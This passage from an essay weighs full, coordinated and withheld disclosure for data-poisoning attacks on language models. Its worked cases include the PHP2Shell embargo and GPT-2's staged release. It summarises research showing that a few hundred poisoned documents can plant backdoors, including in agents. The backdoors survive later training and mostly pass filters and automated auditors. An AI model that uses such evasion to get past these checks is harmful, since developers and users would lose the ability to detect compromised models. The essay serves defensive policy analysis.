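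Few of these people supported full disclosure in the strict sense of telling everyone at once. Schneier wanted researchers to give the maker a few weeks' notice and then publish as promised. He agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible. Murphy had stopped publishing exploit code because he thought a good description served defenders just as well and helped worm writers less. Schneier also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when nobody could easily fix them and an attack would cause serious harm.

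### The legal case for exploit code

Some opponents of full disclosure wanted laws against publishing exploits. Jennifer Granick, who ran Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, argued against such laws in *The Price of Restricting Vulnerability Publications* (2005). She grouped the proposed restrictions by whether they limited who could receive the information, when they could receive it, or what it could contain.

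She thought sharing details only with selected defenders would fail because there is no principled way to select them. Delaying publication could help only until the patch came out, since attackers can work out the flaw by studying the patch, and only if few attackers already knew about the flaw.

Restrictions on content mostly meant restrictions on code, which was a difficult case for Granick because code is both speech and a tool. Computer scientists use it to express ideas precisely, but other people can run it. Someone who reads how to synthesise the polio virus still needs a laboratory, whereas a paper with working exploit code supplies nearly everything an attacker needs. Steven Lipner, Microsoft's director of security, argued that such code would put far more people at risk than would use it to protect themselves. Granick replied that defenders use it to test patches, tune firewalls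 and write rules that detect attacks. She concluded that keeping such code secret does not improve security, and that restrictions would also protect companies from customers and competitors.

She gave examples of how companies used existing laws. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 restricts tools for breaking copy protection. The recording industry threatened to use it against Ed Felten, a Princeton professor who had found weaknesses in a protection scheme for digital music, and Hewlett-Packard threatened a group of researchers who had published a flaw in its operating system. An international treaty on cybercrime went further and required countries to outlaw programs designed mainly for breaking into computers. Security professionals had to lobby for an exception for authorised testing.

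Granick also compared computer security with other sciences. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, biologists debated whether to leave dangerous details out of their papers. Ronald Atlas, the president of the American Society for Microbiology, supported voluntary limits but insisted that papers include the methods so that other scientists could repeat the work.

Her argument applies only partly to poisoning. A poisoned document can be ordinary prose, so it has a stronger claim than code to count as speech. But it can do harm without anyone deciding to run it, if a crawler picks it up and a developer trains on it. She was also arguing against legal bans, and did not object to researchers holding back their code while a maker worked on a patch, which she said most already did.

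### Why Anthropic published the 250-document study

Although a large software company wanted researchers to publish less in 2001, the AI developer Anthropic helped to publish the 250-document study in 2025, which revealed a weakness in its own products and everyone else's. Anthropic acknowledged that the study might encourage people to try such attacks, but gave several reasons for thinking the benefits outweighed this risk.

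- Poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model.
- Defenders should not be caught out by an attack they had thought impossible. In particular, they need defences that work against a small, fixed number of documents.
- The result helps attackers less, because their main problem is getting any material into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee one page could simply make it longer.
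- Attackers also have to design backdoors that survive later training and defences aimed at them.

In the full paper's ethics statement, Souly and colleagues added that the attack was already in the literature, that they had not shown a complete attack on a finished model, and that they were releasing no code or data. This was restrained by the standards of the 1990s. A competent team could repeat the experiment from the paper's description, but the researchers withheld the working code that Schneier thought necessary to make companies take notice.

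Anthropic's reasons resemble the old arguments for disclosing software flaws. "Already in the literature" is a version of "attackers know already", but anyone can check it. The hope of motivating defenders corresponds to the pressure on software makers, though here Anthropic and the other developers have to act. Anthropic did not mention the argument about insiders, but it also applies. If the company had kept the result to itself, it could have prepared its own defences while smaller developers went on assuming that large datasets kept them safe.

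### Whether moving second helps the defender

The claim that poisoning favours defence is new. In ordinary software, attackers can study a released program for as long as they like before they strike. A poisoner has to act before the developer does, and a developer that keeps its training data can search it again years later with a method that did not exist when the attacker wrote the documents.

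But inspection helps only if it can find the poison. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that a single poisoned example is enough to plant a backdoor in some very simple models, if the attacker knows certain facts about the data and the training. They said they had not studied whether a filter would detect that example.

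Tests of filters have had mixed results. The attack by Draganov and colleagues, which passed almost untouched through the main filters, is the best evidence against the claim. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) also provides evidence against it. It reports tests of three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most of these filters, in most settings, found no poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half. However, the filter in *TraceGuard* caught nearly all the poison in datasets of images and captions.

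Draganov and colleagues also tested whether knowing about the attack helps a defender detect it, and found that it helps, but not nearly enough. They used a language model to filter out poisoned examples, once with no information about the attack and once with a full description, which is roughly what a defender would have after reading the paper. Depending on the attacker's target, the filter caught between 0.1% and 1.2% of the poisoned examples without the description and between 1.4% and 5.8% with it.

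Publication may help defenders much more with other attacks. The researchers rebuilt two older attacks that hide information in ordinary-looking answers, and gave a filter the description and the code that the attacker used. The filter removed all 1,035 poisoned examples and none of the 1,035 clean ones. The researchers did not run the same filter without the description, so the test doesn't show how much knowing about the attack helped. Still, the results suggest that publication can help defenders a great deal against some attacks and very little against others, and that a researcher could measure the difference before deciding what to release.

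The defender's other option is to inspect the finished model, which is also unreliable. Draganov and colleagues used an automated auditor, a language model that questions another model at length, and the poisoned models scored about the same as the clean one.

An attacker who moves first can also plan for the defender's reply. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) studied attackers who know how the defender trains and can see the clean data, though the researchers conceded that a real attacker might know less. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the attacker correctly anticipated a training method meant to make models robust and designed the poison for it. The researchers expected defenders to adapt in turn, and thought the side that knew more would usually have the advantage.

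If that is right, the order in which attackers and defenders move matters less than what each side knows, and publication informs both. Defenders can search old data for an attack they have just read about. But new attackers can read the same paper before they plant anything, and developers keep collecting new data. Graf and colleagues note that makers of open datasets publish their exact sources and filtering tools, so an attacker could rehearse against the real filters. Nobody has measured how much this would help attackers. Graf and colleagues also expect models in less widely used languages to be easier targets, because an attacker can more easily supply a large share of the available text. A large company with secret filters therefore probably takes less risk when it publishes an attack than makers of open datasets or developers of models in these languages do.

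### Whether access is what limits attackers

Anthropic is right that a poisoned document is useless until it gets into the training data, but the number of documents needed determines how many times an attacker has to get one in. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the training data, which would have been 260 million tokens for the largest model in the study. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, roughly 600 times fewer.

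Graf and colleagues' estimate for web comments puts 250 documents within reach of automated posting. If each comment counts as one document, an attacker aiming for 0.1% would need more than 100 million attempts, which seems much less feasible. In the same article, Anthropic wrote that the finding made the weakness "far more accessible to potential attackers", which is hard to reconcile with its view that the result is of little use to them.

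The remark about making one page longer is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic reported no test of it, and Souly and colleagues found in a side experiment that models needed more poisoned examples when many appeared close together. They did not expect this to matter in realistic attacks, but it might well affect an attacker who put everything on one long page.

The low number applies only to making a model produce gibberish, which does support Anthropic. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor worked reliably only when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. So attackers probably learned more from the study about making a model produce nonsense than Anthropic acknowledged, but not much about doing serious damage.

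### Later papers and what they released

Two of Anthropic's reasons depended on what researchers had not yet achieved in 2025. Souly and colleagues had no backdoor that survived the later stages of training, and they left backdoors in agents to future work. A year later, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in an agent, and it survived those stages. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both papers. Hu and colleagues are less hopeful about inspection, because filters would need to catch nearly all the poisoned documents, which look like ordinary text. They nevertheless released their code, and their discussion section covers defences and open questions but not the decision to release.

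Other researchers have chosen to release their code. Draganov and colleagues did so although none of the filters they tried reliably stopped the attack. Clarke and colleagues, who showed that a developer who checks a suspicious dataset on its own can miss the poison, judged that publishing would do more good than harm.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. Its attack plants false documents in a collection that a model consults when it answers questions, and does not touch training. The paper describes plans to label its examples as synthetic, attach the correct answers, and keep them out of search indexes where possible. It also promises to notify the maintainers of affected software before a working attack is released, but states that they had not yet been notified.

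*Rapid Poison* (2026) describes attacks on safety systems that developers train on data from real use. Before publishing, the researchers told the organisations they thought were directly affected, got their approval, and left out anything that would serve as a recipe. They still argued that openness about such weaknesses was essential. The supporters of full disclosure in 2001 would have welcomed that argument but objected to the approval, which gives developers back the power to delay that CERT/CC's critics had complained about. They would also have asked what happened to any affected organisation that the researchers had not thought of.

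These choices don't match how dangerous the attacks are. Souly and colleagues withheld the code for a backdoor that makes a model output nonsense, while Hu and colleagues released the code for one that makes an agent run an attacker's commands. The release helps other laboratories considerably, because they can now test defences against the actual attack. But nobody has a patch for it, and it could do serious harm if it worked on a widely used agent. That brings it close to the exception that Schneier made for air traffic control. His argument for openness supports publishing the finding that such backdoors survive training, because every developer needs to know it, but it supports releasing the code much less.

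## The case for telling those who can fix it first

Most people who defended full disclosure in 2001 were willing to give a product's maker a few weeks' warning. Supporters of coordinated disclosure build the whole process around that warning. They reason that if nobody else knows about a flaw, publishing it early exposes users to attacks they would not otherwise face. Since about 2000, these supporters have mostly argued among themselves about how long to keep a flaw secret and who decides when to publish it.

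### From 45 days to 90

In October 2000 CERT/CC responded to the complaint that software makers had no reason to hurry by saying it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker had finished a fix. In 2003 the Organization for Internet Safety set a 30-day guideline to give makers and their customers time to act before attackers had the details.

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let software makers decide when flaws would be disclosed. According to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software, many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team now gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw and publishes at the deadline even if there is no patch. A maker that has nearly finished can get another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

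Ninety days is usually enough to fix a software flaw. Of 1,927 flaws the team counted between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the extra two weeks. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. Google has granted longer extensions in only ten of 2,103 cases. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, weaknesses in the design of computer processors, which the team kept quiet for 216 days.

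In 2021 Project Zero changed its rule to "90+30". If the maker releases a patch within the 90 days, the team gives users another 30 days to install it before publishing the details. A maker that misses the deadline loses this extra time, which is a further reason to meet it. The team does not wait longer than 30 days because attackers study patches and soon work out the flaw for themselves, and from then on withholding the details mostly keeps them from defenders.

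In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial that adds a public announcement to its process, within about a week of reporting a flaw. The announcement names the maker and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline. It leaves out the technical details and anything else that the team thinks would help someone find the flaw. Tim Willis, who introduced the trial, wanted to shorten the delay before users can get a patch at all. For example, the maker of a chip driver may have a fix ready that phone makers have not yet built into their products. Phone makers who see the announcement will know that a fix should be coming and can ask for it.

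### How an embargo works

An embargo on a flaw in open-source software usually works roughly like this. The examples come from PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites.

1. The finder sends the maker a private report, often with the date on which the finder will publish.
2. The maker confirms the flaw, and the two agree on a timetable. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that GitHub's tool for private reports has no field for an embargo date, so they have to work this out between themselves.
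3. The maker writes and tests a patch in private.
4. The maker shares the patch with others who need to prepare. The PHP project releases only source code, as Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, explains, so distributors such as Debian and Red Hat have to build it into the versions that people install. Firewall companies can also use the time to write rules that block the attack.
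5. Everyone releases at the same hour, and the public learns about the flaw. Some finders keep the technical details back for longer.
6. If the secret gets out early, or attacks begin, the participants bring the release forward.

Sharing the patch early lets each company in the embargo protect its own customers on release day, but each added company also raises the risk of a leak. Google Project Zero asks makers not to pass its reports to third parties unnecessarily, because it has seen this lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

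Early knowledge of a flaw is also worth money. *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?* (Shepherd, 2003) criticised the security company Internet Security Systems for its policy of telling paying subscribers about a flaw one day after telling the product's maker. The company left out the technical details, but an attacker who bought a subscription would still learn which part of which product to search.

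The deadline matters as much as the delay, because a delay protects users only if someone uses it to fix the flaw. Users who don't know about the flaw can't press the maker to hurry, and a maker that controls the publication date can keep postponing an awkward fix with few consequences. A deadline makes postponement riskier for the maker if it believes the finder will publish. It also limits how long everyone has to keep the secret, and gives a finder who distrusts the maker a reason to stay quiet in the meantime. Project Zero reports that one maker became 40% faster at responding over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates, though other changes at those companies may explain part of this.

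### Whether AI has made 90 days too long

A 90-day embargo assumes that other people will take a while to find the same flaw, and the 30 days after it assume that attackers need time to turn a patch into an exploit. AI models have sped up both tasks. OODA Loop's *the 90 day disclosure policy is dead*, an extract from a security professional's opinion piece, concludes that makers should now patch every critical flaw immediately.

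The two changes call for different responses. If several people are likely to find the same flaw within days, a secret probably won't last 90 days, and a shorter deadline makes sense. The danger from quick exploits begins when the patch comes out, so a shorter deadline doesn't reduce it, but it helps if everyone releases together. Quick exploits also weaken the case for holding back details after the patch, since attackers will soon have them anyway. Patching immediately works only if the maker knows how, and some flaws are hard to repair without breaking other things.

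Some maintainers have already given up on embargoes. Willy Tarreau, a long-standing open-source developer, told a security mailing list in April 2026 that he had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier. He now removes unneeded details from the description of a fix and releases the fix. Perez (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied from the Debian project that this has the side effect of hiding security fixes. Distributors may be slow to pass on a fix they don't recognise as urgent, while attackers may well recognise it, because they have good reason to examine every change to popular software and can now use an AI model to do so. Project Zero treats a public code change as roughly equivalent to disclosure, even when nobody has labelled it as a security fix.

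Melissa Hathaway, who advised two US presidents on cybersecurity, argues that disclosure can no longer be "reactive or fragmented" now that AI finds flaws so quickly (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*). She calls for a national and international effort that includes governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency services, with large-scale coordination of patching and sustained investment in automated repair. Prioritizing repair is sensible if it has become the slow part, but involving so many groups could also mean that many more people know about each flaw before it is fixed.

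A commenter on Schneier's post expected the large number of reports to drop sharply once AI had worked through a backlog of old, familiar mistakes. If so, makers may need emergency arrangements for a few years rather than a permanently shorter deadline.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released patches for two flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem found in an outside audit. Nobody could show that an attacker could use it. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, and the security team, which decided by consensus, struggled to choose one. The work had no deadline, and it stalled and restarted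 for months. The Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the developers, called the delay "a structural failure".

On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP through an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and later that month the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it. The fix then became the top priority and changed 390 files. Daubois (2026) dates the final version to 18 October in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*.

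The release came 71 days after Calif's report, within the 90 days that Project Zero would have allowed. The contrast with 2024 suggests that outside pressure helped. But by August the developers also had proof that the attack worked, so the case doesn't show what a deadline alone would have achieved.

By October close to 100 companies were taking part in the embargo, and they planned to release on Thursday the 22nd. On Tuesday the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online, along with an anonymous forum post and screenshots of an exploit tool. Calif published a demonstration video by mistake and deleted it, but copies spread. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the Foundation believes the video sped up work on exploits. Another security company, watchTowr, then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The project moved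 the release forward by a day.

Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* describes someone who didn't know about any restrictions. A promise of secrecy among 100 companies can't bind outsiders who hear the news from one of them. The rumours were also poor guidance for defenders. Daubois found that they got the severity right but most of the details wrong, including the most repeated advice.

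Chainguard, which distributes ready-built software, then deliberately broke the embargo by publishing fixed versions at 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, more than six hours before the agreed time. Barnes (2026) gives both sides in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* and thinks Chainguard was wrong. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other companies in the group had confirmed attacks and that much of the story was already public. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the group had seen people probing for the flaw but no confirmed exploits. The Foundation also complained that attackers could study Chainguard's fixed versions while everyone else was still waiting for theirs.

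Later evidence partly supports Lorenc. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, cites a report in which Amazon traced attempts to use the flaws back to 17 October, three days before the leak. But dozens of experts told him that none of the attempts had succeeded so far. Barnes argues that no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it early, because someone is always probing. That seems right for software as popular as PHP, though a confirmed attack would have justified ending the embargo early.

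Lorenc's account also raises a problem for Project Zero's trial of early announcements. On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Lorenc said Chainguard found the flaw that night with its own tools and an AI model, using a basic prompt. Project Zero had reasoned that telling people a product has a flaw helps attackers little, since all complex software has flaws. This was sensible when an expert needed weeks to search a large program. If one night is now enough, naming the product may help attackers a good deal. This is only one case, though, and Chainguard might have found the flaw without the hint. Lorenc also had a motive to stress how easy the search was, because this was part of his defence for releasing early.

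The feared mass attacks did not happen in October. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 attempts on its monitoring servers between 21 and 28 October. Two succeeded, both from the same address and on servers that GreyNoise had left vulnerable. SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, and Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, judged at the end of the month that defenders had largely averted mass hacks. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of successes doesn't prove that the embargo worked, because many experts thought most of the available exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

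Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, wrote that the process was in some ways a model but broke down at the critical moment. That is a little harsh. By the time the news leaked, the developers had finished the patch and distributors were packaging it, so they lost about a day. The same leak in August would have left every site exposed with no patch to install.

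Even so, many sites had no patch to install in October. The project's own patches cover only versions from 8.2 onwards, and Greig cites an estimate from Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive one. To prepare for this, the PHP team had helped coordinate fixes for some older versions and worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare so they could have blocking rules ready before release day. A site behind one of those firewalls could get some protection without changing its own software.

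### What an embargo buys when no patch is coming

An embargo on a software flaw normally ends when the patch is ready, but no patch exists for weaknesses in how AI models learn. A 90-day deadline can push a developer to finish a repair, but not to invent one. If the finder agrees to wait until a repair exists, the embargo has no end date and amounts to withholding the finding.

When a maker says it cannot or will not fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug. It does this to stop makers from dismissing reports too casually. The team thinks that publishing a few unfixed flaws does little harm, partly because a patch usually follows soon after the deadline and partly because a typical report covers only one step of a longer attack. It also says that attackers who rely on published flaws prefer those that need little extra work, such as design flaws.

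This reassurance doesn't carry over well to poisoning. A weakness in how models learn is a design flaw that won't be patched soon. But an attacker still has to get material into the training data, which can take a lot of extra work. So Project Zero's experience doesn't clearly settle whether to publish, and its rule for unfixable flaws was not made for this case.

Supporters of advance notice can reply that participants in an embargo prepare more than patches. Cloudflare's rules were useful on the first day even though they did not repair PHP. An AI developer with early warning could likewise search the data it has collected, build a filter, test its models and limit what its agents may do before the attack becomes public.

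How much private notice helps depends on the attack. A few months' notice of Draganov and colleagues' method would have helped little, because a full description of it barely improved their filter. Notice of the two older attacks they rebuilt could have helped much more. Private notice also has an advantage over both publication and silence, because it can include material that a finder might hesitate to publish, such as the poisoned documents that filter builders need.

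Notice about a particular model can be even more valuable. Someone who discovers a backdoor in a released model may be able to give its developer the trigger, and the developer can then test for the behaviour and perhaps suppress it. A general finding that models can acquire backdoors doesn't give developers a trigger to test, because each attacker chooses a new one. Private notice helps only partly when the fix is to limit what agents can do. The developer can restrict its own products in secret, but companies that run their own agents on the model can't do the same until somebody tells them.

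Machine-learning researchers have used advance notice in several ways. Carlini and colleagues used it to get repairs made, and succeeded with most of the image datasets but reported no change at Wikipedia. Notice seems to have worked best where recipients could make a small, well-defined change, such as adding hashes. *Rapid Poison* also used notice to settle what to publish. *ToxicRAG* promises notice before releasing a working attack, but not before publishing the finding.

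Poisoning also takes longer than a software attack, which reduces the value of an embargo. An attacker who learned of the PHP flaws could try them within hours. An attacker who reads about a way to poison pretraining data has to plant documents, wait for a crawler to collect them, and then wait for a developer to train and release a model, which takes months. Publication therefore gives developers some warning, though less for fine-tuning, which they repeat more often. The delay doesn't help if an attacker planted documents before the paper came out, but an embargo could then make things worse, because developers outside it would keep training without knowing what to look for.

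## The case for withholding the method, and where the three positions part

Some people argue that researchers should withhold the method when nobody can fix the attack. Researchers can still announce the finding.

### Why secrecy makes sense when nobody has a fix

The details of an attack help defenders mainly by letting them build a defence, so if nobody can build one, the details are useful mostly to attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Publishing it would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities, but centrifuge designs don't help anyone build better bunkers. The attack by Draganov and colleagues is a milder case, since a full description of it barely improved their filter.

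Secrecy is also easier to reverse than publication, because a researcher who withholds a method can still publish it later if someone invents a defence. That is a reason to wait when nobody knows whether publication would do more good than harm. It is a weaker reason if attackers are already using the method, because waiting then harms people too.

Defenders can sometimes act on a warning without knowing the details behind it. On 2 December 2026, US officials announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also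 called for a faster switch (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The discoveries remained unpublished, but operators didn't need them because they already had better encryption to switch to. AI developers have no safer way of training to switch to, so a warning about poisoning without the details would help them less.

### Swire's model, and attackers who can keep trying

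Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton White House on privacy, asked why programmers believed there was "no security through obscurity" while soldiers believed that "loose lips sink ships". According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he concluded that each group was right about its own circumstances. He sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

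| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Disclosure is clearly worthwhile in the open-source case and clearly not in the military case. The information-sharing case is harder because disclosure would help both attackers and defenders a lot. The natural response is to tell only selected defenders, as when the FBI and the CIA exchange intelligence. In the public-domain case, disclosure makes little difference to security.

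The three positions on poisoning correspond roughly to three of these boxes. Supporters of full disclosure treat an attack as an open-source case, supporters of withholding treat it as a military one, and supporters of coordinated disclosure treat it as information sharing, at least until the deadline. Much of their disagreement is therefore about facts, so people who share the same values could still put the same attack in different boxes.

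Swire also tried to explain why secrecy works worse for computers than for armies. An early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but a survivor will step around the pit next time and can tell friends where it is. How long the trick works depends on how often people attack, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they pass it on. Attacks on computers take little effort and are frequent (the US military was reporting more than 10,000 a month on its computers), and attackers share their results online, so a hidden weakness won't stay hidden for long.

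When Swire posted a later draft to the Full-Disclosure mailing list in 2004, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity called it "academic fluff". He objected to Swire's example of a program that freezes permanently if a hacker looks in the wrong place. Swire had written that this might stop a hacker with only one copy. Aitel replied that one copy was enough, because a hacker can restore a program to its earlier state and rerun it without limit. Swire admitted that the example could be better but took the reply as support for his main point, that the number of attempts matters most.

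Aitel didn't accept this. He said they were using "attack" to mean different things. To a researcher, attacking a program means searching it for flaws on one's own machine, which is different from breaking into somebody's network. He was right that Swire's model doesn't distinguish the two. But if anything, this weakens the case for secrecy in ordinary software, because attackers can learn even more easily than Swire supposed, and without anyone noticing.

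The distinction matters more for poisoning. An attacker can study how models learn by fine-tuning a small model at home as often as they like, so secrecy about a general weakness in learning may not last. But they can't practice on a frontier developer's private pipeline. Each real attempt takes months, and the attacker learns little from a failure because they can't tell whether a filter removed the poisoned documents or the model didn't learn from them. Swire's reasoning therefore supports keeping a developer's filters and data sources secret more than it supports keeping a general method secret.

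His model is also hard to apply precisely. Adam Shostack argued in *Swire on Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that people can't easily estimate how much attackers learn, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that the amount of learning was often hard to estimate. Nobody outside the underground market for flaws knows how well that market works, either.

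### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-2

AI researchers had their own argument about withholding in 2019. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. In February it announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model and release a much smaller one, as "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

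After first releasing a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, OpenAI released larger versions in stages: 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also gave four research organisations early access and built a detector for GPT-2's text. The detector recognised about 95% of what the largest model wrote, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

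Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported within days that researchers in language processing had reacted mostly negatively to the plan, and that some saw no reason for the secrecy except publicity. Others tried to show that it was futile. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, although none of them had publicly released a full-size version.

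When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that determined people could build such a model without its help. This outcome fits almost any view of the policy, since the delay may have prevented some misuse, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Chip Huyen, an engineer quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, thought the work was too easy to replicate for a staged release to be of much use, but saw some value in the precedent.

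Few developers followed it at first. According to The Decoder, most tested their models, added safeguards and then released them. Developers who staged a release could also lose control of it. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In 2026 Anthropic returned to withholding with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws. It at first gave the model only to selected organisations for defensive work.

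OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 but withheld the weights, so any skilled group with enough computing power could still rebuild the model. Researchers who describe a poisoning method but withhold their code get a similar kind of protection. It will delay a skilled attacker for as long as it takes to write the code, and it may stop an unskilled one altogether.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

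Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford University, noticed that both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed their arguments from software security. OpenAI had adopted the idea of responsible disclosure. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news for study, argued that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to know the attack. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticised OpenAI because he didn't think such models were dangerous. When he released his own model, he accepted that they were dangerous and said this made openness more important.

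Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments worked for software because patches are often quick to write, complete and easy to deliver, and because other people are quite likely to find the same flaw. None of this has to be true in another field, so they set out the conditions that the answer depends on.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or heard it from other attackers. But Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers shouldn't justify publishing on the grounds that a rival group would soon publish the result, or that earlier papers had already revealed most of it. If every group reasoned like this, nobody would hold anything back. They want researchers to choose the policy they would like the whole field to follow. This would rule out one reason Souly and colleagues gave for publishing, that their attack was already in the literature.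 The rule makes sense for a race between laboratories, but it seems too strict for results that are already in print, because withholding those protects nobody.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read, which depends on whether they follow research at all and whether the paper contains everything they need or only one piece of a long project. Knowledge meant for defence can help them too. When the Grover team used their detector to discard the fake articles it could recognise, the remaining articles were harder to detect. An attacker with the detector could do the same.

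To judge how much publication helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe again start with what people would have known without it. Warning people about the one obvious way to misuse a technology is redundant, but a warning about one hidden flaw among many can be valuable. They then consider how many more people would work on a solution after publication, and whether an effective solution is possible and could spread. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every user at once. Spreading a solution is much harder when thousands of people have to replace hardware, as with the master-key locks whose weakness a researcher published in 2003.

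These conditions imply that publication matters most to people of middling ability. Someone who can't apply the knowledge gains nothing from it, and someone as capable as the researcher might have discovered it alone. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range between them the "Goldilocks zone". It extends up to very capable attackers if only a handful of scientists in the world could have had the idea, and down to amateurs if the release includes an exploit that anyone can run. A paper's central idea therefore helps strong attackers most, its code helps weaker ones, and a model's weights help people who can't afford to train it.

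They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software. But they were considering the misuse of AI, not attacks on AI. In one of their cases, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice by phone. The fraud exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which a software patch can't fix.

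Several of the conditions change when the AI model is the target:

- The people who have to act are mostly AI developers, not the general public, so a solution would spread more easily than one for telephone fraud.
- A solution may not exist. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a superficial change could remove the weakness or whether it lies in the fundamentals of the system. For swapped images a superficial change is enough, but learned backdoors seem to be fundamental.
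- The publication is less complete as a weapon. Someone who downloads a text generator can start misusing it that day, whereas a poisoner still faces the problem of access that Anthropic stressed.
- Weights lose most of their value to attackers, because a backdoored laboratory model gives them no influence over somebody else's model.
- Large developers are more likely than most defenders to have made the discovery themselves, which makes a warning to them less valuable. They can still be caught out, though, as the 250-document result showed.

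The case for publishing findings about poisoning is stronger than Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion about misuse suggests. Their framework gives less support to publishing code that generates poisoned material, because amateurs could use that code but couldn't have developed it themselves, and those who can post web comments already have some of the access needed.

### What secrecy costs everyone else

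Private warnings tend to miss smaller developers, such as a university group that trains on web pages. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and when nobody has the authority to make them all adopt a defence. Makers of smaller models fit this description quite well. Frontier developers are closer to the military case, because a researcher can identify and write to them.

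Secrecy also leaves outsiders unable to check what a developer tells them. A company could announce that it had found and stopped a serious attack, and nobody else could tell whether the attack was serious or the defence worked. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge this drawback, pointing out that openness gives outsiders some view of the research inside laboratories, which they need to hold those laboratories accountable.

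Companies may have other reasons for keeping quiet. Swire predicted in 2001 that businesses with monopoly power, and government agencies, would hide more than was good for society. His later article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes security motives for secrecy from competitive ones. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer that withholds research on poisoning is protecting the public, hiding a weakness from its customers, or keeping a good defence from its rivals.

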